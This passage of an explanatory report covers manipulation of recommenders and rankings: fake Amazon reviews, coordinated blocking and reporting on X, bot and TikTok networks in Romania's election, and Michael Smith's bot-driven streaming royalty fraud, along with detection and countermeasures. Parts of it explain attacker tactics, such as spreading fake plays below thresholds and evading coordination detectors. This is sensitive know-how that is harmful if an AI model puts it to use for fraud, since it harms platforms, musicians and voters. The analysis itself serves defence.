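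The researchers also grouped about 65,000 home and kitchen products without using any known cases of fraud. Two of the 20 groups contained 3.4% of the products but about 70% of the suspected review buyers. This test is partly circular, because the detector that identified the suspects relied on some of the same network measures as the grouping. Innocent products can also share reviewers, for example through Vine, Amazon's programme for giving products to reviewers.

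### Enforcement in 2026

Sellers still openly solicit fake reviews, often through Facebook, according to *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has opened several investigations into large companies. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews, including whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fake ones up. It has made no finding against Amazon.

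In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned writing, buying and selling fake reviews since October 2024. It covers AI-generated reviews and star ratings without text. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). Regulators also pursue shops that hide bad reviews. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the fashion retailer SHEIN would pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including that it suppressed negative reviews.

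The maximum fine is large compared with what a seller gains from a fake review. If a fake review of the $25 product brings in five extra sales, the seller makes about $21 after paying for the review. A 1-in-2,500 chance of the full fine would offset that profit. But sellers are hard to reach. He et al. matched about 70% of the products to US trademark records, and 84% of those had sellers in China.

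### Choosing where to intervene

Each measure acts at a different point, and each puts some of the burden on honest people.

| Measure | Where it acts | How attackers can get around it | Burden on honest users and sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase | Before a review counts | Refund the reviewer | People who bought the product elsewhere lose their say |
| Less weight for new accounts | When the shop adds up clicks or ratings | Recruit people with established accounts | Newcomers have less influence, and products they like spread more slowly |
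| Cap per account group | When the shop adds up clicks or ratings | Spread accounts over many groups | A household, office or fan club may count as one or two people |
| Delayed counting | Between the response and the total | Start the campaign earlier | New sellers wait longer for their first ratings |
| Legal action | Outside the shop | Operate from abroad | Sellers must check how their staff and agencies obtain reviews |

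Account-age weighting suits fake clicks, because attackers often create accounts in bulk. It would do little against bought reviews, because sellers recruit experienced reviewers. A cap works better against a large group, provided the shop has already identified the group correctly. If the 20 accounts in the kettle example count as at most three visitors, the similarity is 0.11, and it stays there even if the group grows to 200.

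Delaying the publication of reviews involves a similar tradeoff. Holding reviews for 53 days could have kept half of those that Amazon later deleted from affecting a rating, provided Amazon could detect them as quickly before publication as after. But it would also leave an honest new seller without ratings for almost two months. A shop could instead publish most reviews promptly and hold only those for products with suspicious reviewer networks.

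For suspected sellers, He and colleagues favour demotion in search results over a ban. Demotion removes the main financial benefit of buying reviews, including the exposure that currently outlasts them. A ban would harm a wrongly accused seller more and give competitors a stronger reason to frame a rival by buying reviews for its products. Demotion can still harm an innocent seller, so the shop should offer a quick appeal and restore the product's position if the seller wins.

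## Coordinated accounts on X and TikTok

Organised blocking can reduce the reach of a person's posts. CVE-2023-29218, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how several Twitter accounts could lower another account's reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting it together. Such databases mostly list programming errors, but this attack used features available to every Twitter user.

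### A vulnerability entry for mass blocking

Twitter, now called X, published part of its recommendation code at the end of March 2023. On 1 April, a developer in Argentina posted a warning that the code allowed "coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse", according to CyberScoop's *Twitter's recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds*.

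Coordinated blocking can suppress all of an author's posts when it lowers a reputation score attached to the author. Suppose a ranking formula multiplies each post's score by its author's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1. If 500 accounts block an author and the reputation falls from 0.8 to 0.4, all the author's posts lose half their score, even for readers who have never interacted with those accounts and would have enjoyed the posts. Writing a better post helps only a little, because its score is halved too.

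*CVE-2023-29218* (2023), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10, or high. NVD's analysts judged that the attack requires no special access and little skill, and that it neither steals nor alters data. The whole score comes from loss of availability, as it would for an attack that knocks a website offline. According to the entry, people exploited the flaw in March and April 2023. But its references are the developer's warning, the code, a blog post and three tweets, so it provides little evidence of how often this happened or how much reach anyone lost.

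Twitter replied that letting negative reactions affect ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability", and the entry has been labeled "disputed" since June 2023. Twitter's position was reasonable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomes the high weight on predicted negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want.

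A thousand blocks can mean that an author has harassed a thousand people, or that someone posted the author's name in a large group chat. A platform that ignores the blocks fails to protect people from harassment, but one that counts them all lets groups use blocking to attack an author. One Twitter user suggested to Elon Musk, the company's owner, that only blocks and reports from accounts with a blue check should count. Anyone could buy a blue check for about $8 a month, so a thousand of them would have cost an attacker about $8,000 for one month, and blocks and reports from users who didn't pay would have been ignored.

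A block should always remove the author's posts from the blocker's own feed, and a report should always reach a moderator. Neither has to lower the ranking of the author's posts in other people's feeds, and the platform can require better evidence before lowering it.

### What X's current code does with a report

X has moved some way in this direction. On 13 August 2026 it published the weights that its For You feed uses in production, which its January release had left out. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them for the Russian site SecurityLab:

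| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction the next day. The weights apply to each viewer's predicted actions, not to the likes or reports a post has already received. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all.

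Comments in X's code give two further reasons to expect mass reporting to have a limited effect. A negative reaction mainly changes what the system recommends to people who behave like the person who reacted. It also counts for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed, so a group that reports a post after opening it from a chat link should achieve much less.

The published scoring formula therefore doesn't have the 2023 weakness in its old form. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August code, points out that coordinated reports could still affect the probabilities the model learns in training, or act through moderation and safety systems outside the formula.

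An invented example shows why the training route matters. A viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 0.2% chance of replying and a 0.002% chance of reporting it:

score = 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 5 − 0.00002 × 234 = 0.025

Suppose a campaign of reports leads the model to raise the last probability from 0.002% to 0.01%. The score then falls by almost three-quarters, to about 0.007. A rare signal needs a large weight to be useful, but that weight also makes the score sensitive to tiny errors in predicting the signal.

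Nobody outside X can say whether a realistic campaign would move the prediction that far. The attackers would have to get the target's posts into their own home feeds, perhaps by following the target for a few weeks. They would also have to resemble the target's real audience, or the target would mostly lose exposure among users like the attackers. X could find out by adding simulated reports to a private copy of its training data and measuring how much the target's predicted exposure falls among ordinary users.

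Safety labels are another possible route. X hides posts with certain labels from people who don't follow the author but can still show them to followers, so an author may keep getting likes from regular readers while no longer reaching new ones. One of these labels comes from a deliberately broad spam filter. X is testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month. If those users can also appeal, the tool gives them some of the recourse the Argentine developer complained of lacking.

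### Fake accounts and inflated views in 2026

In August 2026 X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, which it suspected were Chinese. About 200 of the accounts had posted about American data centres, claiming, for example, that the centres were driving up household electricity bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X suspended accounts that broke its authenticity rules. X gave no figures for reach or engagement and did not explain what the other accounts were doing.

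The 200 accounts relevant to the political story are thus 0.1% of the headline number. X called the data centre debate legitimate, and many Americans with no link to China make the same points. Removing the accounts doesn't show whether those points are right or how many people heard them from a bot.

A few weeks later, fake videos of celebrities began to appear on X. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 of them, all with CNN's logo, in which well-known actors seem to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. At least eight posts carried the videos on 11 and 12 September. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed the accounts that posted them to a Russian network called Matryoshka. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes an October Bloomberg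 report that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of such videos.

A high view count is easy to mistake for a large audience. Four different claims are at stake, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What these reports offer |
|---|---|---|
| Bots raised the displayed count | Server logs, or ratios that real audiences can't produce | Bloomberg's finding |
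| The recommender then showed the video to more real people | Exposures among established accounts, with and without the fake views | Nothing |
| More people talked about the subject | Posts by real users, compared with the period before | Nothing for the celebrity videos |
| Viewers changed their minds or votes | An experiment, or a close substitute for one | Nothing |

X's published scoring formula has no term for how many views a post has, which is some reason to doubt the second claim. Fake views could even hurt a post, because X lifts one post from a small account towards the 15th or 16th place in a feed only if that post has fewer than 1,000 impressions. A thousand bot views would disqualify it if X counts them as impressions.

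Fake accounts can still matter in other ways. Bots that like and share a video create training data as well as views. People can also see the count, and the experiments with planted votes on comments showed that false popularity can attract real approval. A network with thousands of new accounts could also exploit the small-account boost, since each account might qualify. X limits this risk by boosting only one such post per feed.

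Earlier evidence suggests that much of Matryoshka's activity reached almost nobody. According to Odessa Journal, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, concluded that the operation had failed to engage real users. Its posts on the social network Bluesky averaged less than one like each. Some of its TikTok videos had ten times as many likes as views, a clear sign of bought engagement that a platform can easily check.

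Another Russian campaign, Storm-1516, has had more success. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University measured this by following 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, as they explain in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Each story contained a word that almost nobody had used alongside his name before, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". Linvill and Warren compared the share of X posts about Zelenskyy that contained the word before and after the story appeared. In the week after its release, a story made up about 8% of all posts about him on average.

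This is good evidence that a planted story can take over part of a conversation. The campaign paid influencers to pass the stories to communities that were inclined to believe them, so fake accounts were not the only cause. A keyword count also includes people who share a story to debunk it. Linvill argues that the campaign may not be aiming to make people believe the stories, because politicians who see everyone discussing corruption may respond to the discussion.

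### Romania's annulled election

The most serious allegations about coordinated accounts concern TikTok and Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed far behind, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned heavily on TikTok and declared no campaign spending.

On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified summaries from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The domestic service, the SRI, described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 but had done little before those two weeks. According to the files, one TikTok user had given about $381,000 in a month to other users, including some who promoted Georgescu. The files also described an online marketplace that had recruited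 influencers to make paid videos about the qualities of an ideal president. The videos didn't name a candidate, but many of the comments on them named Georgescu.

The files compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere and suggested that a state was behind it, but they didn't include the technical evidence outsiders would need to check this.

TikTok denied that it had treated Georgescu differently from other candidates. It initially reported removing only small networks that had promoted him or a rival. It later announced the removal of more than 27,000 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had promoted Georgescu and the far-right party AUR. The later announcement is much stronger evidence of large-scale coordination, but it doesn't show who paid the seller or how much the accounts changed what real users saw.

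In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced the money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate. The party said it had paid for a campaign to encourage voting. Someone may have hijacked the campaign by filling the comments with Georgescu's name, or the campaign's vague description of an ideal president may just have fit him.

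A February 2025 analysis by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described the combined use of coordinated accounts, which posted the same terms in large numbers of comments to make them trend, and influencers, who didn't always know whom they were helping. This could plausibly manipulate a recommender, because comments are an engagement signal and the influencers already had real audiences.

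The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. Four days later, with voting in the run-off already under way abroad, it annulled the whole election. The court held that non-transparent use of digital technology in the campaign, in breach of electoral law, had distorted voters' choice and the candidates' equal chances, and that undeclared funding had made the campaign unfair. It didn't estimate how many votes the TikTok campaign had changed.

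The dispute over the ruling centers on that gap. Defenders argue that secret funding breaks the law whether or not it works, and that a court can't wait years for a study of voters. Critics reply that a court should not cancel millions of votes based on intelligence summaries. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepted that a court may annul an election in exceptional cases but warned against relying solely on classified intelligence. Romania barred Georgescu from the new election, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

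Only TikTok could determine how much the accounts changed what its recommender showed. It could take its logs from November 2024, remove every response from the accounts it later deleted, and recalculate which videos would have reached real users' feeds. A sharp fall in Georgescu's exposure would indicate that the accounts had started a loop that real viewers then carried on, while little change would indicate that his reach came mostly from real appeal. Even a large fall wouldn't show how anyone would have voted without the accounts. The recalculation could also miss some of the accounts' effect, because the logs would still include real people who liked a video because bots had made it prominent.

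### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to look for this sort of weakness before it affects an election. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and TikTok.

Each of these platforms must assess how its service could harm elections, public debate and other interests listed in the law. It must do this at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover the design of the recommender and how people could manipulate the service with fake accounts or automation. The platform must then take reasonable and proportionate measures to reduce these risks, such as testing and changing the recommender. An independent auditor checks compliance every year at the platform's expense. If the auditor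 finds failings, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify doing something else.

Platforms must also explain to users the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. When a platform restricts the visibility of a post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules, it must normally give the author reasons and allow a complaint. This would help an author whose posts lost reach after moderators accepted a wave of false reports. It is less clear whether this would help an author whose posts fell because a model predicted more reports, since ranking formulas routinely lower some posts.

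The law doesn't set a maximum number of fake accounts or a time limit for detecting them, so an auditor can find that a platform has a sensible process without showing that the process stops attacks.

The European Commission opened a formal case against TikTok over the Romanian election on 17 December 2024. It is investigating whether TikTok properly managed the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommender, and how TikTok handled political advertising and paid political content. Earlier that month, the Commission had ordered TikTok to preserve internal documents on those subjects. It had announced no preliminary findings in the election case by February 2026, when it published some against TikTok in a separate case about addictive design. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or close a case by making the platform's commitments binding.

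The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to request data, which outsiders need. In October 2026, a chart showing a drop in automated internet traffic convinced many people that Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres had silenced Russia's propaganda bots. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, found that much of the supporting evidence was anecdotes about how social media felt. *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes* (Heer, 2026) quotes her warning that such claims have become harder to investigate as platforms have reduced access to data.

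### Finding accounts that act together

A single coordinated account can look entirely normal, so detectors search for accounts that resemble each other more than chance would allow. A typical method has five steps:

1. Choose traces that independent people rarely share. Useful ones include the same unusual text, the same link posted within a minute, or reports against the same obscure accounts.
2. Count the traces that each pair of accounts has in common.
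3. Work out how many they would share by chance, given how active each account is and how popular each target was at the time.
4. Link the pairs that share far more than that, and look for dense groups among the links.
5. Check the groups against evidence of a different kind, such as shared devices, sign-up times or payments.

Step 3 takes the most care. Suppose that in one week two accounts each report 20 posts out of 10,000. If they choose at random, the expected overlap is 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04 posts, and only about one pair in 3.5 billion would share five or more. But 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so you would still expect one or two innocent pairs to share that many.

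People don't choose which posts to report at random. If two accounts follow the same political dispute and each reports 20 posts from the same 100, the expected overlap is four, so sharing five is unremarkable. Analysts account for this by reshuffling the real data many times, changing who reported what but keeping the number of reports by every account and against every post in every hour. A pair is suspicious only if its real overlap is higher than in nearly all the reshuffled versions. Analysts can also give more weight to obscure targets, since two accounts reporting the same viral post is weak evidence of coordination.

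This test also flags genuine campaigns. A trade union may ask its members to post the same sentence at noon, and a charity may give its supporters a template for their posts. The posts match in timing, wording and target, so only the separate evidence in step 5 can distinguish these campaigns from one operator pretending to be many people.

Attackers can adapt to each step by rewording their posts, spreading them over several hours and adding random activity. Rewording takes almost no effort with a language model. Shared targets are harder to disguise, because the accounts in a network have to act on the same target to do much for it.

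### Discounting, slowing and removing

Once a platform has found a group, it doesn't have to choose between trusting and deleting it. It can count the group as fewer people. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much independent information a group provides when its members tend to agree:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of accounts and r is the average correlation between their choices, from 0 for independent accounts to 1 for identical ones.

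| 1,000 accounts that are … | r | Count as |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slightly alike, such as fans of one band | 0.01 | 91 |
| Run by one operator with some random activity | 0.5 | 2 |

The bottom row is the result a platform wants. In the middle row, however, a correlation of just 0.01 removes nine-tenths of the influence of people who merely share a taste, and a recommender depends on shared tastes. It makes more sense to measure r only on the agreement that chance and popularity don't explain, and to apply the discount only to groups that have also failed a check for deception. For reports, the discount should affect the ranking but not the moderators' queue, because a thousand people may have witnessed the same abuse.

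Rate limits restrict how often one account can act, so they work against a few hyperactive accounts but not against a big network, where 1,000 accounts can each report a target once. X's requirement that a post have appeared in the reporting user's home feed is more useful against such a network, because it limits which reports count.

A platform can also show a post to followers immediately but delay recommending it more widely while it checks a sudden burst of activity. A delay of a few hours could stop a fake trend that has to peak on one evening. It would have done less in Romania, where the network was active for two weeks. It would also slow genuine breaking news.

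Platforms most often respond by removing the accounts, with mixed results. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, regularly tests platforms by buying fake engagement. In its test of seven platforms, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 likes, comments and other interactions. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts on average, the highest rate in the series so far, but fake engagement was still cheap and easy to buy.

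TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, or about 960,000 a day. Antipov (2026) argues in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* that this total measures the moderators' workload better than their success. Most of those accounts may be crude spam. TikTok also found a network of six accounts in Kazakhstan with almost 493,000 followers, and removing those six could matter more than removing a million accounts that nobody follows.

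Some evidence suggests that using account behaviour to rank posts, without deleting anything, can help. In 2018 Twitter began to rank posts partly by signals such as one person opening several accounts at once, or activity that looked like a coordinated attack. In early tests, abuse reports fell by 4% in search and by 8% in conversations. Fewer reports could mean less abuse or just less visible abuse. Twitter also changed its treatment of trolls and coordinated groups together, so the figures don't isolate the effect on coordination.

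A platform could produce better evidence by publishing, for each network it has already caught, how many real users saw the promoted posts before detection, how long detection took, and how many of the operators returned. To test the discount, the platform could at first apply it to only a random half of newly found groups and compare how much real exposure the two halves' targets get over the next month. The platform would have to exclude the most dangerous groups from the test, because a network that incites violence should not go undiscounted to serve as a control.

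## Fake listeners on music streaming services

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used thousands of fake accounts to play AI-generated songs billions of times on services such as Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. On 6 October 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He must also forfeit $8,091,843.64.

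The fraud was aimed at royalties, which Smith earned on each play whether or not a real person heard the song. The indictment doesn't mention recommendations, but music services also use plays to decide what to recommend, so fake plays on this scale could affect what real listeners hear.

### How a fake play earns money

Most streaming services set aside a share of their revenue each month and divide it in proportion to plays:

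payment = royalty pool × (payee's plays / all plays)

Suppose 1,000 real subscribers each add $3 to the pool and play 600 songs a month. The pool is $3,000, and each of the 600,000 plays earns half a cent. A fraudster then adds one account that also contributes $3 but plays the fraudster's own songs 19,080 times. The fraudster's songs earn about $93, and the real musicians' income falls from $3,000 to about $2,910.

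If the service instead divided each subscriber's $3 among the musicians that subscriber played, the fake account could collect at most $3, which is less than the price of its subscription. That system would also move money from honest musicians whose fans play music all day to those whose fans listen less.

### Smith's arithmetic

The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how Smith created his fake listeners. He bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the United States and abroad to open accounts under invented names. He usually chose family plans, which cost less per person. A Manhattan financial firm supplied debit cards for dozens of made-up employees, so that the accounts seemed to have different owners. The accounts ran in browser tabs on rented cloud computers and connected through virtual private networks to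 hide that one person controlled them.

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a summary of the business. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 fake listeners each:

52 × 20 = 1,040 listeners

1,040 × 636 plays = 661,440 plays a day

At his estimate of half a cent per play, that came to $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

At 2.5 minutes a song, 636 plays would take 26.5 hours. They fit into a day only if the average play lasts at most about 2 minutes 16 seconds, and at that length the average account would be playing music around the clock. Plays could be this short if the songs are short or the software skips ahead, since Spotify, for example, counts a play after 30 seconds.

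Smith later had as many as 10,000 active accounts. In February 2024 he wrote that his music had produced more than 4 billion plays and $12 million since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play. The indictment alleged that he had fraudulently obtained more than $10 million. He agreed to forfeit $8.1 million in the final settlement of the case.

### Six years of warnings

In March 2018, a distributor, a company that delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, told Smith that one of his songs showed signs of abuse. He denied any fraud. That October, the distributor told him it had received several abuse reports from different services and planned to remove all his releases.

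This led Smith to tell two associates, in emails the same month, that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". His own catalogue was too small, so he turned to the chief executive of an AI music company. Under a contract from February 2019, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue. Smith gave the songs randomly generated titles and credited them to invented artists such as "Calm Baseball" and "Calorie Screams".

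In March 2019 a streaming service concluded that Smith had manipulated plays. He demanded that it restore his music and complained that it had withheld his money. By June he was reporting 88 million total plays and about $110,000 a month, and was asking for another 10,000 songs.

The next intervention in the indictment came four years later when, in March and April 2023, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) stopped paying Smith and challenged him about the plays. The MLC is a non-profit that collects certain songwriting royalties from US streaming services. Smith's representatives insisted that he had written the songs himself. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports that the MLC had asked how he could produce so much music so quickly. At 10,000 songs a month, he would have had to finish one every 4.3 minutes, day and night.

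Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024, and he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy in March 2026.

The MLC identified the fraud about six years after the scheme began, but it had only started operating in 2021 and says it caught the fraud early. It was well placed to notice because it receives data from many streaming services and pays songwriters or their publishers. Services often pay musicians through distributors, and Smith used at least three, so the MLC could see more of his plays together than any one distributor could.

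Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) argues that detection worked but the streaming services went on paying. This is broadly right, but it overlooks the service that withheld money in 2019. After Smith was indicted, Spotify said that only about $60,000 of the alleged $10 million came from its service, and credited its own defences. Outsiders don't know how many plays his bots generated on Spotify, so they can't tell how much of the low figure is due to detection and how much to his focus on other services.

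### Why checks on single songs failed

A service can check each song for a sudden rise in plays, or for more plays than an unknown artist should have. Smith could stay below any limit on plays per song by spreading his plays across more songs. His 661,440 daily plays come to about 66 per song across 10,000 songs and about three per song across 200,000.

The same plays look very different when a service adds them up in other ways.

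| Total | Smith's own figures for 2017 | Honest explanation for a high total |
|---|---|---|
| Plays per song per day | 66, if spread over 10,000 songs | A modestly popular song |
| Plays per account per day | 636 | A shop that leaves music on all day |
| Plays per payee per day | 661,440 | A star, or a label that collects for many artists |
| Plays per payee per day, divided by that payee's listeners | 636 | Very few for an audience of over 1,000 accounts |

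The last total is the most useful because it distinguishes a large audience from a small one that plays songs nonstop. A few people may play one artist's sleep music all night, but 1,040 accounts that average 636 plays of the same payee's songs are very unlikely to be ordinary fans.

Prosecutors compared Smith's plays on YouTube Music in April 2023 with Taylor Swift's. Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026) reports that his songs had 80.9 million plays, roughly nine times as many as her entire catalogue. According to Novaknown, the comparison covers only family plans, on which Swift had 9.3 million plays, so the ratio is 8.7. Her total on the service would have been higher, and counting only Smith's preferred type of account makes him look bigger.

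Smith's 80.9 million plays in a month averaged about 2.7 million a day. If all 10,000 of his accounts had been active on YouTube Music that month, each would have played his songs about 8,090 times on average. The average would be about 19 plays per person for Swift if her 9.3 million plays came from, say, 500,000 people.

A service can calculate these totals from data it already has, but it has to know which payees and accounts belong together. Smith's invented artists each had a small total, and only their combined total was extraordinary. To group payees, a service could ask distributors for the verified identity of whoever ultimately receives the money. To group accounts, it could use shared payment cards and sign-up patterns, along with the methods described earlier for finding coordinated accounts.

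A fraudster can respond by having each account play fewer songs. At 30 plays a day per account, or 75 minutes of music, Smith would have needed about 22,000 accounts instead of 1,040 to produce the same number of plays. He could also have had the accounts play other people's songs to disguise the fraud, although those plays would have earned him nothing.

### Did the fake plays change recommendations?

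The court documents provide no evidence that Smith's fake plays affected recommendations to real listeners. The indictment alleges that he diverted royalties, but it doesn't describe any real listener finding his songs through a recommendation. No streaming service has published a comparison of its recommendations with and without his plays.

Smith's method was also probably a poor way to influence a recommender. To reach real listeners, an attacker has to connect a song to music they already play, as the fake shoppers connected the toaster to the popular kettle. If Smith's accounts played only his songs, they would have linked those songs to each other but not to anything popular. Spreading the plays thinly across his songs would also have kept each one low in any ranking by popularity.

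Other fraudsters do want an audience. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, notes that some people buy plays to make a track look more popular than it is. False popularity attracted real listeners in the Music Lab experiments, so fake plays can plausibly start a feedback loop on a streaming service too, especially if the fake accounts also play well-known songs of the same kind.

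Spotify says that plays it identifies as artificial don't help a song in its recommendations. The rule suggests that the company sees a risk, but doesn't show how large the effect would be without it. It also doesn't affect fake plays that Spotify fails to detect.

A service could measure how fake accounts affect its recommendations by recalculating them without those accounts' activity, as TikTok could for the Romanian election. It should do this separately for schemes like Smith's and for those that mix in popular songs, because the results could be very different.

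### Deezer's approach to AI-made songs

Deezer, a French streaming service, tries to identify AI-generated music when someone uploads it. In January 2026 it reported receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39% of new uploads. It classed up to 85% of plays of these tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue.

The 85% figure is high partly because few people choose to play these songs. If a track has three real plays and 17 fake ones, 85% of its plays are fake. The same 17 fake plays would make no visible difference to the percentage for a hit. The figure also depends on Deezer's own judgement of which plays are fraudulent.

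Deezer's detector relies on traces that music generators leave in the sound. Many generators first produce a compressed version of the music and then expand it into a full recording. In 2025 Deezer's researchers explained that the expansion creates small peaks at regular intervals in the recording's frequencies. Their positions depend on the generator's design rather than on the song, so a fairly simple program can learn to recognise them. But speeding up a track shifts the peaks, and a generator with a different design may leave different ones, so Deezer has to keep updating and testing the detector.

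Deezer labels tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated and removes them from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, though people can still search for them and play them. Removing them cuts a possible feedback loop, since fake plays can no longer lead the recommender to offer these tracks to real people. The removal wouldn't stop a scheme like Smith's, whose accounts went directly to his songs. To counter such schemes, Deezer separately excludes fraudulent plays from royalty payments.

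How a song was made also doesn't reliably show whether its plays are real. According to Novaknown, Smith's lawyers say he began in 2017 by using bots on his own catalogue, which an AI detector would not have flagged. Under Deezer's rule, a musician who releases AI-generated songs loses recommendations even without faking any plays. A service might have other reasons to exclude such songs, such as its listeners' wishes, but to catch fraud it makes more sense to examine the plays.

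### Spotify's minimum of 1,000 plays

Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only for tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. A minimum like this makes it harder to earn royalties by spreading fake plays thinly over many tracks. Smith's 2017 rate was about 241 million plays a year. If he had divided them evenly among four services and 200,000 songs, each song would have received about 300 plays a year per service, and none would have qualified under Spotify's rule.

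But he could have used fewer songs. With about 60,000 songs per service, each would have just passed the minimum with fewer than three plays a day. The rule limits how thinly a fraudster can spread plays, but still allows them to be spread much too thinly for fraud to show up in a check on single songs. It also means that honest musicians with small audiences no longer earn anything from their songs.

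Spotify also charges labels and distributors for each track with flagrant artificial streaming. This gives distributors a reason to check their customers, and a per-track charge is particularly expensive for someone with 60,000 songs. In September 2025 the company said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, and announced a filter to identify people who upload spam and stop recommending their tracks. Filtering by uploader is better suited to countering Smith's method than filtering song by song, provided a banned uploader can't easily return under another name.

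### Making the fraud unprofitable

CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* points out that, on many services, fraudsters can collect more in royalties than they pay for subscriptions until someone catches them. For example, if a family plan costs $15 a month for six accounts, each account costs $2.50. An account with 636 plays a day, at half a cent a play, earns $95.40 a month and covers its monthly cost on the first day.

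A service could cap payment at each account's first 1,000 plays a month. The fake account would then earn $5 instead of $95.40, and Smith would have needed almost 20,000 accounts to collect what 1,040 had earned him. Opening accounts was already so laborious that he paid people to do it. But each account would still make a profit of $2.50. To remove that profit, the service would have to stop paying after 500 plays, or about 17 a day, and many real people listen to more music than that. A cap is more useful for forcing a fraudster to use more accounts, which makes the fraud easier to find.

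Withholding payment is more precise than deletion because it affects only the suspicious plays. It also works better when the service is unsure whether plays are fake, since it can hold the money while it investigates and release it if the plays turn out to be real. An honest musician may need the money in the meantime, so the service should set a deadline for the investigation and share enough evidence for the musician to respond.

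A scheme can continue when only one payer withholds money. The MLC stopped paying Smith in the same spring that his songs reached 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music, but he could still earn recording royalties, which the services pay through distributors.

Sharing information between companies would address this directly. In March 2023, more than four years after his first distributor had threatened to remove his music, Smith assured another distributor that he wouldn't engage in fraudulent streaming. A shared record of confirmed cases might have led that company to refuse him. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025), published in WIPO Magazine, describes the industry as increasingly working together on the problem. But one company's mistake could then harm a musician on every other service. A shared record should therefore include the evidence as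 well as the accusation, and companies should correct it when an appeal succeeds.

### What prosecution adds

Forfeiture alone is a weak deterrent. If fraudsters have a one-in-ten chance of being caught and lose only what they took, they keep 90% of it on average. Prison adds a penalty beyond losing the money, and prosecutors asked for a sentence of nearly four years. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people commit this fraud partly because they see little legal risk.

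Smith's lawyers replied that the publicity was already a deterrent and that no individual musician had suffered meaningful harm. Most musicians did lose very little, because the $8.1 million was spread over seven years and a great many people. McEvoy puts worldwide streaming revenue in 2024 at more than $20 billion, and $8.1 million is about 0.04% of that. But the total loss was still $8.1 million, and the lawyers' argument would excuse any theft spread across enough victims. McEvoy also writes that streaming fraud diverts billions of dollars. The Smith case documents only a small fraction of that, so the rest would have to come from many other schemes.

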